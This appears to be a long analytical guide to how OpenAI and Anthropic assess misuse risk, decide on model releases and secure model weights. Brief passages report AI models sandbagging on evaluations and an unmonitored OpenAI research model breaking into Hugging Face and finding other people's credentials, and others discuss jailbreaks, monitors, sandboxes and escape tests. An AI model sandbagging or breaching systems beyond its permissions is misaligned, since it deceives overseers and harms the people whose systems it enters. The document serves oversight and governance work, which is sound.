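If testers get a model to complete a dangerous task, the model can do it, but if they fail, either the model can't do it or they haven't found how to get it to. More effort can therefore raise the estimate of what a model can do, but later failures don't disprove an earlier success.

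Companies try to narrow the gap through elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. However, scaffolds improve after release. A model might also sandbag, or underperform on purpose. If OpenAI cannot overcome this, it may assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

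Testers can also miss a capability by chance. Suppose a model completes a task in one attempt out of 50, and each attempt is independent. Testers who try ten times will see no success about 82% of the time, while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%. Repeated attempts are especially worrying for cyberattacks, because a hacker can see at once which attempt worked, whereas someone with 200 sets of instructions for growing a pathogen may not know which one is right.

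The lower bound applies only to the tested task. A model might answer every written question about virology and still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory, so a high score can overstate the real danger, even though a low score can understate it. Whoever prepares the file should explain how the tested task differs from the real one and whether that difference probably makes the score overstate or understate the danger.

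It is hard to know how large a margin to add for what the testers missed. Anthropic used to specify a sixfold buffer in its testing method but dropped it in 2024 because the science was too immature to support a precise figure. Further testing can also change an estimate substantially. OpenAI reported in September that it had suspected its Astra model of having Critical cyber abilities and, within weeks, concluded from more tests that it did. Constantin, citing the chief scientist's account, reported that OpenAI had left a different model, the one that broke into Hugging Face, unmonitored because it underestimated what that model could do. An estimate that is too low can therefore do damage long before anyone proposes a release, because staff also use it to decide how carefully to guard the tests.

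### Challenging the file

At OpenAI, the SAG is the main group that challenges the evidence before a release. But it also approves the threat models that the tests are based on, so if it has overlooked a way of misusing a model, it may well not notice that a test for that misuse is missing.

Outside experts could notice such a gap, and the SAG may ask for their opinions. OpenAI also works with outsiders to test models and safeguards, but only when it judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The company therefore decides whether it needs a second opinion and whom to ask. A firmer rule would require an outside test for any model close to a threshold, including one that OpenAI's staff had judged to be just below it.

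In November 2026 OpenAI went further and let four outside organisations work within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems as their work requires, and can talk to the researchers responsible. This access provides far better evidence than a finished report. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

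These assessors are mostly studying whether models pursue harmful aims of their own and whether OpenAI would notice, so their findings may add little to a file on misuse by customers. They also face limits on what they can publish, which thezvi sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

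Anthropic relies more on its own staff. It must share the complete, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with everyone who has regular clearance. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the complete version. Anthropic narrowed the rule because the company was growing and because some details might be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely. This is a reasonable security measure, but it means fewer employees can read those details.

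The policy also entitles these employees to the final report but sets no date for sharing it. Anthropic could comply by circulating the report after the chief executive and the RSO had approved it. The 200 readers could then object to the decision, and perhaps influence the next one, but they would not have tested the evidence beforehand. Outside reviews of the published report come later still. Only the internal feedback on the draft is certain to come before the decision, and Anthropic sets no minimum number of people who must give it. It could easily send the draft to some of the 200 a week before the decision.

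### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose each of two reviewers misses one unsafe release in five. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same release 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer only repeats the first one's evidence, they both miss it 20% of the time, which is no better than one reviewer alone. In either case, the file for a missed release would show two approvals.

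Real reviewers fall between always copying each other and always judging independently. If the second reviewer copies the first in half of cases and judges the rest independently, together they miss 12%.

Adding more reviewers does not help much if they all depend on the same tests. Suppose the tests fail to reveal the danger in 10% of unsafe releases, so that nobody reading the results could spot it, and each reviewer's own mistakes raise their total miss rate to 20%. Two reviewers whose own mistakes are independent would together miss about 11% of unsafe releases, and two hundred would still miss 10%. Two hundred employees reading a Risk Report cannot find an ability that the testers never found, unless some of them know things that are not in the report.

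At least one reviewer should have access to the model and the raw results, and should record a view before reading anyone else's conclusion. A virologist who designs a new test adds more than another executive who reads the summary. Adding independent reviewers also leads to more objections to safe releases. If two independent reviewers each wrongly object to one safe release in ten, at least one of them will object to 19% of safe releases.

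### One risk team or several

Deciding where the specialists should work raises the same problem of shared evidence. OpenAI began with a central team. Under its December 2023 framework, the Preparedness team did the research, testing, monitoring and forecasting, called on other teams where necessary, and combined the results in regular reports to the SAG. In August 2026, the Financial Times and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of what had happened to the team.

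The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and divided its work by subject among existing teams. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying the change would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reported that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, would stay at OpenAI and work on the risks of self-improving AI.

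OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. In *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), a spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

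In both accounts, senior specialists are responsible for separate subjects. The accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a Preparedness team, though this may partly be a disagreement over the word "team". In its statement, OpenAI identifies one person to whom all the specialists report but names no head of Preparedness, a post it still listed in its governance framework in May.

The best reason to spread specialists across teams is that they learn about a model sooner. A biologist who works beside the engineers building a filter can point out a design flaw that a separate risk team might not find until a week before launch, when the news would be unwelcome. A central team can also become isolated, and others may then treat its report as a formality.

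Specialists in separate teams may apply different standards, and each sees only part of the risk. A cyber team might judge a weakness in account checks tolerable for its own work without realising that the biology team's safeguards depend on those checks. Managers with products to ship can also move a specialist to other work. A central team is better protected from this, and its members have less reason to fear that a bad result will delay their own project.

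The specialists' reporting line also matters. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July 2026 OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. If Jain's specialists belong to the merged group, the person at the top of their reporting line is also responsible for research progress. The merger would then bring closer cooperation between safety and research but also weaken the specialists' independence.

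A company can get most of the benefit of both arrangements by letting specialists work wherever they are most useful and having a small central group compile the file. That group would need to have no responsibility for launches, see the raw results directly, and have the right to commission its own tests. It should also write the overall judgement, because three reports on separate subjects are not an assessment of the whole model.

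### How the preparation fails

A shortage of time is the easiest problem to spot. Anthropic found in 2024 that comprehensive testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so it lengthened the interval to six months. It also now allows a 30-day gap before a Risk Report appears, so that writers don't have to rush in late changes, although the report may be a month out of date. For a single release, leaders can ask when the last results arrived and whether there was time to repeat a surprising one. If the company had already announced the launch date, they should also ask whether any result could have changed that date.

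Summaries can remove doubt without anyone lying. Testers might write, "We got past the filter in 3 of 400 attempts, but we had only two days and no virologist." Their manager shortens this to "The filter held in over 99% of attempts", which becomes "Safeguards robust" on the slide for the chief executive. Each version is a fair summary of the one before, except that the time limit and the lack of a virologist have been left out. The testers should approve the final wording, and leaders should receive the original paragraph with it.

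The file may also describe a version of the model that customers will never use. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside testers worked on snapshots from different stages of its training and safeguard development, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Early testing leaves time to fix the problems it finds, but a jailbreak that fails on an early snapshot might work on the released model.

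Testers deliberately measure ability on a version that hardly ever refuses, because refusals would hide what the model knows. They need to test safeguards on the finished product, with the same filters, tools and account checks that customers will meet. OpenAI requires a reassessment when a change in release conditions means an existing report no longer reasonably applies, for example if the company lets customers retrain the model. It ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a smaller or modified copy of a model that was below the High threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant rise in ability. The file should identify the exact version behind each result and list every change made since, so that someone can notice any reason to suspect such a rise.

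## What leaders must find, and the decisions open to them

The signatories need a rule for reaching a decision from the file. OpenAI requires the safeguards to be strong enough, however much good the model might do. Since February 2026, Anthropic's leaders have had to explain whether a model's benefits justify the remaining risk. A very useful model with mediocre safeguards might therefore fail at OpenAI and pass at Anthropic.

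### OpenAI's test

Before OpenAI releases a model that has reached its High threshold, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines High as an ability that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical as an ability that opens a new route with no ready precedent. Models that reach Critical also require safeguards during development.

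To pass the test, staff must make at least one of the Safeguards Report's arguments, such as that monitors will stop an attacker in time, for every plausible known way a malicious user could cause the harm. A model fails if even one of these ways has no such argument against it, so the test is quite demanding in principle, but it doesn't cover ways that nobody has thought of.

OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently". If skilled testers need 40 hours to get past a filter, one reviewer might consider that sufficient, while another might point out that a terrorist group has more than 40 hours. Both views are consistent with the framework. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The governance framework OpenAI published in 2026 refers to "acceptable"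 risk and "appropriate safety margins", which are no more exact.

Loose wording may be justified, since a fixed number of hours could be out of date within months. With loose wording, the numbers have to come from the pass marks staff set for each safeguard. Leaders should check when staff set them, because a pass mark chosen after the results came in is a very weak test of the safeguard.

### When nobody can rule the danger out

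Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stronger safeguards to models they had not shown to be dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of safeguards that included filters on questions and answers and tighter security. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it treated the threshold as crossed. OpenAI followed the same reasoning with Astra's cyber abilities in 2026.

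This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weaker safeguards, which suits a field with poor tests. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

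Anthropic found in 2025 that it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place as a precaution, on its own and at reasonable cost. If the next level had required security that no company could yet build, treating the threshold as crossed would have meant stopping work, and leaders would have had a strong reason to find that the model was still below it. GovAI reports that the old policy's incentive not to declare a threshold crossed was one of the justifications for Anthropic's later rewrite.

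A threshold also becomes less useful once every new model is presumed to be over it. It no longer helps leaders tell models apart, so almost everything depends on the safeguards.

### Weighing risk against benefit

The only benefits Anthropic counts in its comparison are those to the world, so revenue alone would not be a reason to release a model. Counting these benefits is reasonable, because a model that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair it as well as those who attack it. A rule based only on the risk from attackers could keep a good defensive tool from hospitals and banks. But the benefits and harms have no common unit. The benefits are also easy to see and arrive within weeks, whereas the harm is a small chance of something that has never happened. Executives whose company earns money from those benefits will probably find them persuasive.

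Anthropic promises to maintain safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. But it sets no level of risk that would be too high for any benefit to justify. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets such a limit for industrial hazards. It regards a risk above the limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below the limit, it expects operators to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. An AI company could adopt both rules.

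### The promise that Anthropic removed

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI takes this to imply a pause whenever the safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception a good deal by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government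 to regulate.

Anthropic's main stated reason for the change, as for most of version 3.0, was that a careful company that stops alone leaves AI development to careless ones. It added that one company might be unable to build some of the higher safeguards by itself. RAND, an American research institute, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the first policy.

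Critics replied that the promise had been useful even if Anthropic might not have kept it, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps a regulator's attention. GovAI doubts that Anthropic would face the same reaction if it admitted to an unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and then justified the release. GovAI also reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the commitment was binding. And if the problem is that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should be pressing harder for laws that bind them all.

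GovAI nevertheless came to support the change, with reservations, because it preferred a company that admitted its limits. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.

Both sides have a point, and later events support each a little. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause even where none of its remaining commitments required it, and it has since held back models. But these were its leaders' own choices, and an employee who thinks the next model should wait can no longer point to a sentence in the policy that says so.

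### What rivals do

Under both policies, the safeguards a company must have can depend on its competitors. Before OpenAI relaxes its requirements in response to a less careful rival, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has released. It must also share information to support its claim that it remains more protective than the rival.

Two companies that both followed this rule could not push each other's safety standards down, because each would have to keep its standards higher than the other's, but a third company that ignored the rule could lead both to lower theirs. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise should limit the damage, but only weakly once a dangerous model is on sale, because almost any further release will seem to add little risk by comparison.

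The framework doesn't apply these conditions when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) considers rivals' models in an ordinary review. The group could accept a doubtful safeguard because a competitor's is worse, and OpenAI would not have to announce any adjustment. A careful chief executive would ask whether the group would have reached the same view if the competitor did not exist.

Anthropic's clauses mostly work in the other direction. Anthropic lists three situations:

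- If it has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes the lead has gone.
- If all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay.

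The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen, but could not replace Anthropic's researchers, would trigger neither. The second also requires strong evidence about every competitor, so one secretive or careless competitor would keep it from applying.

Anthropic uses a different procedure when it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high but goes ahead partly because its own models would add little to that risk. The Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how far the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a "major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must also approve the report.

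Approval by directors and trustees is a useful check because every company can make the marginal-risk argument at the same time. Three companies with equally dangerous models could each cite the other two to justify a release, and each would be right that its own release added little risk. Directors and trustees are better placed than a launch team to notice that this argument would justify almost any release.

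The policy does not specify who decides whether competitors played a major role in the conclusion. If the chief executive and the RSO do, they also decide whether anyone else has to approve their decision. A simple check is to delete every sentence about competitors from the report and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the role was major.

### A residual-risk sum

None of these rules requires a number, but leaders can use a rough calculation to find where their decision is weakest. As an invented example, suppose people make 100 serious attempts a year to carry out a biological attack with a model's help. Suppose also that this help would turn failure into success in 2% of attempts, and that 5% of people get past the safeguards meant to block it.

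100 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 attacks a year

That is one extra attack every ten years, or 0.1 a year. If 20% get past the safeguards, the estimate rises to 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years. If attacks occur independently, the chance of at least one extra attack in a given year rises from about 10% to about 33%. A company that tolerates at most 0.2 extra attacks a year would release the model in the first case and hold it back in the second.

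The three inputs are multiplied, so doubling any of them doubles the answer. The input that could be wrong by the largest factor matters most. Suppose the staff's estimate of the number of attempts could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and so could the 2%. Either error alone would put the answer between 0.05 and 0.2. If the share getting past the safeguards could be anything from 1% to 40%, that error alone would put the answer between 0.02 and 0.8.

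This share is often the least certain input, because it comes from tests against paid testers who imitate attackers. If the testers get through once in 20 attempts, the best estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%, which includes both cases above. With 20 successes in 400 attempts, the interval narrows to between 3% and 8%. Even then, the result applies only to attackers who work as the testers did.

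Attackers also share jailbreaks, and one that works on every dangerous topic could let nearly all of them through at once, which would raise the estimate to two attacks a year. If there is a 10% chance that such a jailbreak circulates all year, and 5% of attackers otherwise get through, the average is 0.29 attacks a year (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2), almost three times the original estimate.

The calculation is most useful when run backwards, starting from the number of attacks leaders would tolerate. If that number is 0.2 a year and the other inputs are unchanged, the break-even share of determined attackers who get through is 10%. Leaders can then ask their staff whether they can show that fewer than one in ten would get through. This is a much better question than whether the safeguards are robust, and the staff may have to admit that they don't know the answer.

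### The possible decisions

Leaders can approve a model outright when the risk stays within the tolerance across its whole plausible range. This should be the usual result for a modest update, since OpenAI expects most releases to need few safeguards beyond those already in place. For a model near a threshold, leaders will usually be choosing among the options between outright approval and refusal.

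Leaders can decide to release a model only to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, limited the model to chosen organisations so that they could secure their own software. It later extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Restricting access reduces the number of attempts at misuse and lets defenders repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool. But every added organisation has employees who might misuse the model and accounts that someone might steal, and restricting access does nothing to prevent theft from Anthropic itself.

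No threshold in Anthropic's policy required this decision, so the leaders used their discretion. Version 3.0 had removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which had only ever been an ability under assessment. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The caution therefore had some basis, though outsiders could not tell exactly how much.

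Leaders can also approve a model with conditions. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. When the filter catches an attacker's request, the attacker gets only the weaker model's help. Innocent users whose requests are caught by mistake still get an answer, so Anthropic can make the filter stricter than it could if it refused those requests outright. The protection depends on the filter detecting dangerous requests, including disguised ones, and on the weaker model being safe enough to answer them.

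A delay is useful if the company uses the time. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph saying that Anthropic decided to require a higher standard than it then met, and so delayed the training. No incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

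Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones. Of the three measures, the pause on releases is most directly relevant to misuse by customers.

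The benefit of the training delay is open to dispute. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which favours a much longer slowdown, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate is probably so much shorter than the six-week delay because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. It doesn't include the effects of the pause on releases or any benefit from the better security. The delay could still be a good decision if it made the weights much harder to steal.

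Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. The delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the objection about readiness still holds, and it applies to the filters too. A condition such as "until outside testers get through in fewer than 2% of attempts" could be checked, unlike "until the filters improve".

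Outright refusal is rarer in the written rules. When OpenAI's SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, it recommends stronger ones or different terms of release, so when it rejects a plan it usually also says what would make the release acceptable. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that he doesn't explain how he would find this out. A refusal also leaves the company holding a dangerous model, so the decision should cover who may still use it, for what, and whether the company keeps the weights.

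Finally, leaders can withdraw a model after release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because small misuse would probably come to light before large misuse and the company could then switch the model off. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks, which often leave traces, than for biology, where someone who has already copied out a working method for making a pathogen no longer needs the model. A company cannot withdraw published weights. Customers who have built products on a model will resist losing it, so leaders should arrange a safer replacement before they need one.

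### What to write down

OpenAI requires a written justification for accepting a risk, which could form part of a fuller record. The example record below is for the hypothetical model in the calculation. In this example, the company's leaders have not seen enough evidence for a general release.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and terms | Final version of 4 May, on the company's own servers, for 50 vetted laboratories |
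| Finding | Safeguards adequate for these customers, but not yet shown to be adequate for the public |
| Estimate for general release | 0.1 attacks a year, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.8 against a tolerance of 0.2 |
| Weakest number | Share of attackers who get past the safeguards, based on 20 test attempts |
| Role of rivals' models | None; the finding stands without them |
| Signatures and dissent | Chief executive and safety officer approve; the head of biology wanted one more test first |
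| Conditions | Identity checks on every user, with a named manager responsible |
| Reopen if | A jailbreak works for more than 24 hours, someone steals a laboratory's account, or customers gain the ability to retrain the model |
| Expiry | Eight weeks, after which access ends unless the leaders renew it |

The conditions for reopening the decision need more care than the rest. Someone has to watch for each one, and the record should state what happens if it occurs while the executives are away, for instance that access closes until they decide. If the leaders relied on a rival's model already being available, the list should include the rival withdrawing that model. Companies rarely think of this, presumably because they have already used the comparison to justify their decision by the time they sign.

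The expiry date means that a temporary approval ends if nobody acts, instead of lasting until someone finds the time and nerve to end it.

### Rules rewritten before a launch

The main warning sign is a company rewriting a rule shortly before it would have stopped a model. This doesn't prove bad faith, because companies often learn that a rule is badly drafted only when a model comes close enough for them to apply it. But that is also when they have the strongest incentive to conclude that it is badly drafted.

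Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each AI safety level (ASL) by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, and on 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, without having defined the tests for ASL-4. Critics accused the company of abandoning a commitment just as it fell due. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not naturally come grouped in levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The March revision also added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

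The timing fits the warning sign better than the effect does. The old promise would have delayed Claude Opus 4 only until someone had written the tests, and dropping it did not weaken the safeguards on that model. It did weaken later decisions, because under the promise Anthropic would have settled the next set of tests before it had a model waiting for them. Anthropic never settled them in that form, since version 3.0 abandoned the ladder of levels eleven months later.

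A less famous change is a better example. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is plausible, but the standard was about to apply for the first time, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier version.

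A company can guard against this suspicion by applying a looser rule only to models it has not started training. If it can't wait, it should record what the old rule would have required and have someone other than the signatories approve the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose policy changes, but the board approves them after consulting the LTBT, so the directors can ask which upcoming model the old wording would have affected. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and also decides whether to release the model.

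## Tying the decision to the company's security controls

When leaders approve a model for 50 vetted laboratories, their decision limits only the people who have to ask the company for access. It doesn't stop a thief who has a copy of the weights or an employee who can already run the model at work. The company depends on its security controls to enforce the decision, so the signatories need to know how well those controls work.

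In the invented residual-risk example, 5% of attackers got past the safeguards, which led to 0.1 extra biological attacks a year. If a thief posted the model's weights online, attackers would face no safeguards and the figure would be 2 a year. A 3% chance of that raises the average to about 0.16 (0.97 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 2), and a chance of just over 5% raises it to the tolerance of 0.2. The leaked weights would also remain available in later years.

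Unapproved internal use is easier to miss, since nobody has to break in. A company may build a research model it never intends to sell, so no release decision covers it. Such a model was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Controls that carry out the decision

OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models in storage and in transit, and its access controls include detailed logs and approval by more than one person. A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a thief who controls that computer may not need to break the encryption. Someone reading the logs might detect such a thief, but only if the people whose actions they record cannot edit them.

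When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, it also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because the files are so large, the limit slows a theft and gives the security team more time to notice it. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and only 20 gigabytes a day can leave without raising an alarm, a thief would need 100 days to copy them undetected.

Requiring a second person's approval makes theft by an insider much less likely. Suppose 50 people can reach the weights, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of being willing to steal them. There is about a 4.9% chance that at least one is willing, but only about a 0.12% chance that at least two are. Most of that benefit disappears if the second person approves requests without reading them, or if an attacker takes over two people's accounts.

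OpenAI screens employees and contractors and monitors its internal systems for unusual activity. Monitoring has to continue after hiring because screening can't identify someone who becomes open to bribery later. Anthropic plans to go further once its models can automate AI research, by keeping central logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. Those logs would need protection because they would be worth stealing.

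Isolated test systems matter because staff have to test dangerous abilities with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026, the company's models run in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with outgoing connections restricted by default.

Some trusted customers need answers that the filters would block. Anthropic exempts some of them from its filters, and OpenAI runs a trusted access programme for people who defend computer systems. The company needs to check who is using such an account as well as who opened it, because someone else may later get hold of it. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models found working credentials for other people's accounts on the public internet, and a criminal could find a vetted laboratory's credentials the same way.

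A technical lock on launches would prevent anyone from releasing an unapproved model by mistake or on purpose. For each version of a model, engineers can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The signatories would then electronically sign a record containing the fingerprint, the required filters, the permitted customers and an expiry date. The company's servers would load a model only if it matched a valid record, so the launch would fail if an engineer substituted a retrained version or removed a filter.

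Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes such a lock in its framework, but OpenAI has built an off switch called Control Room. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (ITHome, 2026) reports that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to add it to each experiment. The same infrastructure would be a sensible place for a launch lock.

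Companies publish little about which manager owns each control. The owners below are suggestions, and so is the evidence listed for leaders to see before they sign.

| Control | Owner | Evidence for the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption and access logs | Chief information security officer | How many people and programs can reach the weights; results of the latest attempted theft by testers |
| Approval by two people | Head of infrastructure, with a second approver from security | Share of requests refused; every emergency bypass since the last review |
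| Screening and monitoring of staff | Chief information security officer, with human resources and legal | Former staff who kept their access; time taken to investigate alerts |
| Isolated test systems | Head of research, to a design that security has approved | Which protections are off; any runs without monitoring; results of the latest escape test |
| Identity checks | Executive in charge of the product | Share of testers' fake applications that succeeded; accounts overdue for a new check |
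| Launch lock | Head of infrastructure | Attempts to launch without a valid record, including planned tests |

Leaders should be careful with a report full of zeros. If the second approver has refused no requests all year, every request may have been proper, or the approver may be agreeing to everything. A security team can find out which is true by submitting a few improper requests.

### What the security standards certify

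OpenAI lists ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits among the ways it checks its security. Companies in many industries use both, and neither was written for AI models.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company decides which parts of its business to include, identifies the risks to information in those parts, chooses controls and keeps checking that they work. The 2022 edition lists 93 possible controls, and the company has to justify leaving any out. A certificate normally lasts three years, and an auditor returns each year.

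In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Only security is required, though a company can add other subjects, such as confidentiality. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

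Both give leaders some assurance that the company follows its own procedures. But neither specifies how strong an attacker the company must be able to stop, and neither addresses whether a model is safe to release. A company might also leave its research computers out of the audit, so leaders should ask for the audit's scope and any exceptions the auditor noted, as well as the certificate. In May 2026, OpenAI published its list of certifications and audits, and its models first reached the internet from a restricted research system. The company could have met both standards in full and still had that problem.

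RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal model weights. It also defines five security levels, each by the strongest kind of attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers | $10,000 and several weeks |
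| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million and ten people for several months |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | $10 million and a hundred people for a year |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | $1 billion and a thousand people for years |

These levels are more useful to someone signing off on a model, because they can be compared with the attackers in the risk assessment. If staff are worried about a well-funded terrorist group, SL2 is too low. But RAND doesn't certify companies, so a company's claim to have reached SL3 may rest on its own judgement unless it hires outsiders to check.

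Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that can automate AI research or could replace the few experts able to develop new biological or chemical weapons. For models that could help a novice make a known weapon, it recommends precautions only against opportunistic theft, such as central control over the software that staff install. These precautions may be too weak, since a criminal group could steal such a model and sell it to many novices.

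### Controls that bind the chief executive

Anthropic's most demanding recommendations apply once a model could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or once AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. A company should then be able to argue strongly that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy and controls that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold includes the central logs and ambitious security research, but in it the company does not promise to restrict its chief executive in this way.

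The security controls include the chief executive mainly because somebody might steal their password or threaten their family. An attacker who takes over the chief executive's account gains all its access, so it is safer if the account cannot reach the weights at all.

A written rule is not enough, because a chief executive can usually dismiss the people who enforce it. The company could require that any access to the model weights have a second approval from someone only the board can dismiss. Changes to the controls would need the same approval. Otherwise, the chief executive could order an engineer to remove them before accessing the weights. A copy of the access log would go directly to a director. These controls need not slow an emergency response if the chief executive can still shut down a model alone.

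Directors can test whether the security controls bind the chief executive by asking what would happen if the chief executive phoned the engineer on duty at midnight and demanded a copy of the model weights. If only the engineer's willingness to refuse would stop the transfer, the controls do not yet bind the chief executive.

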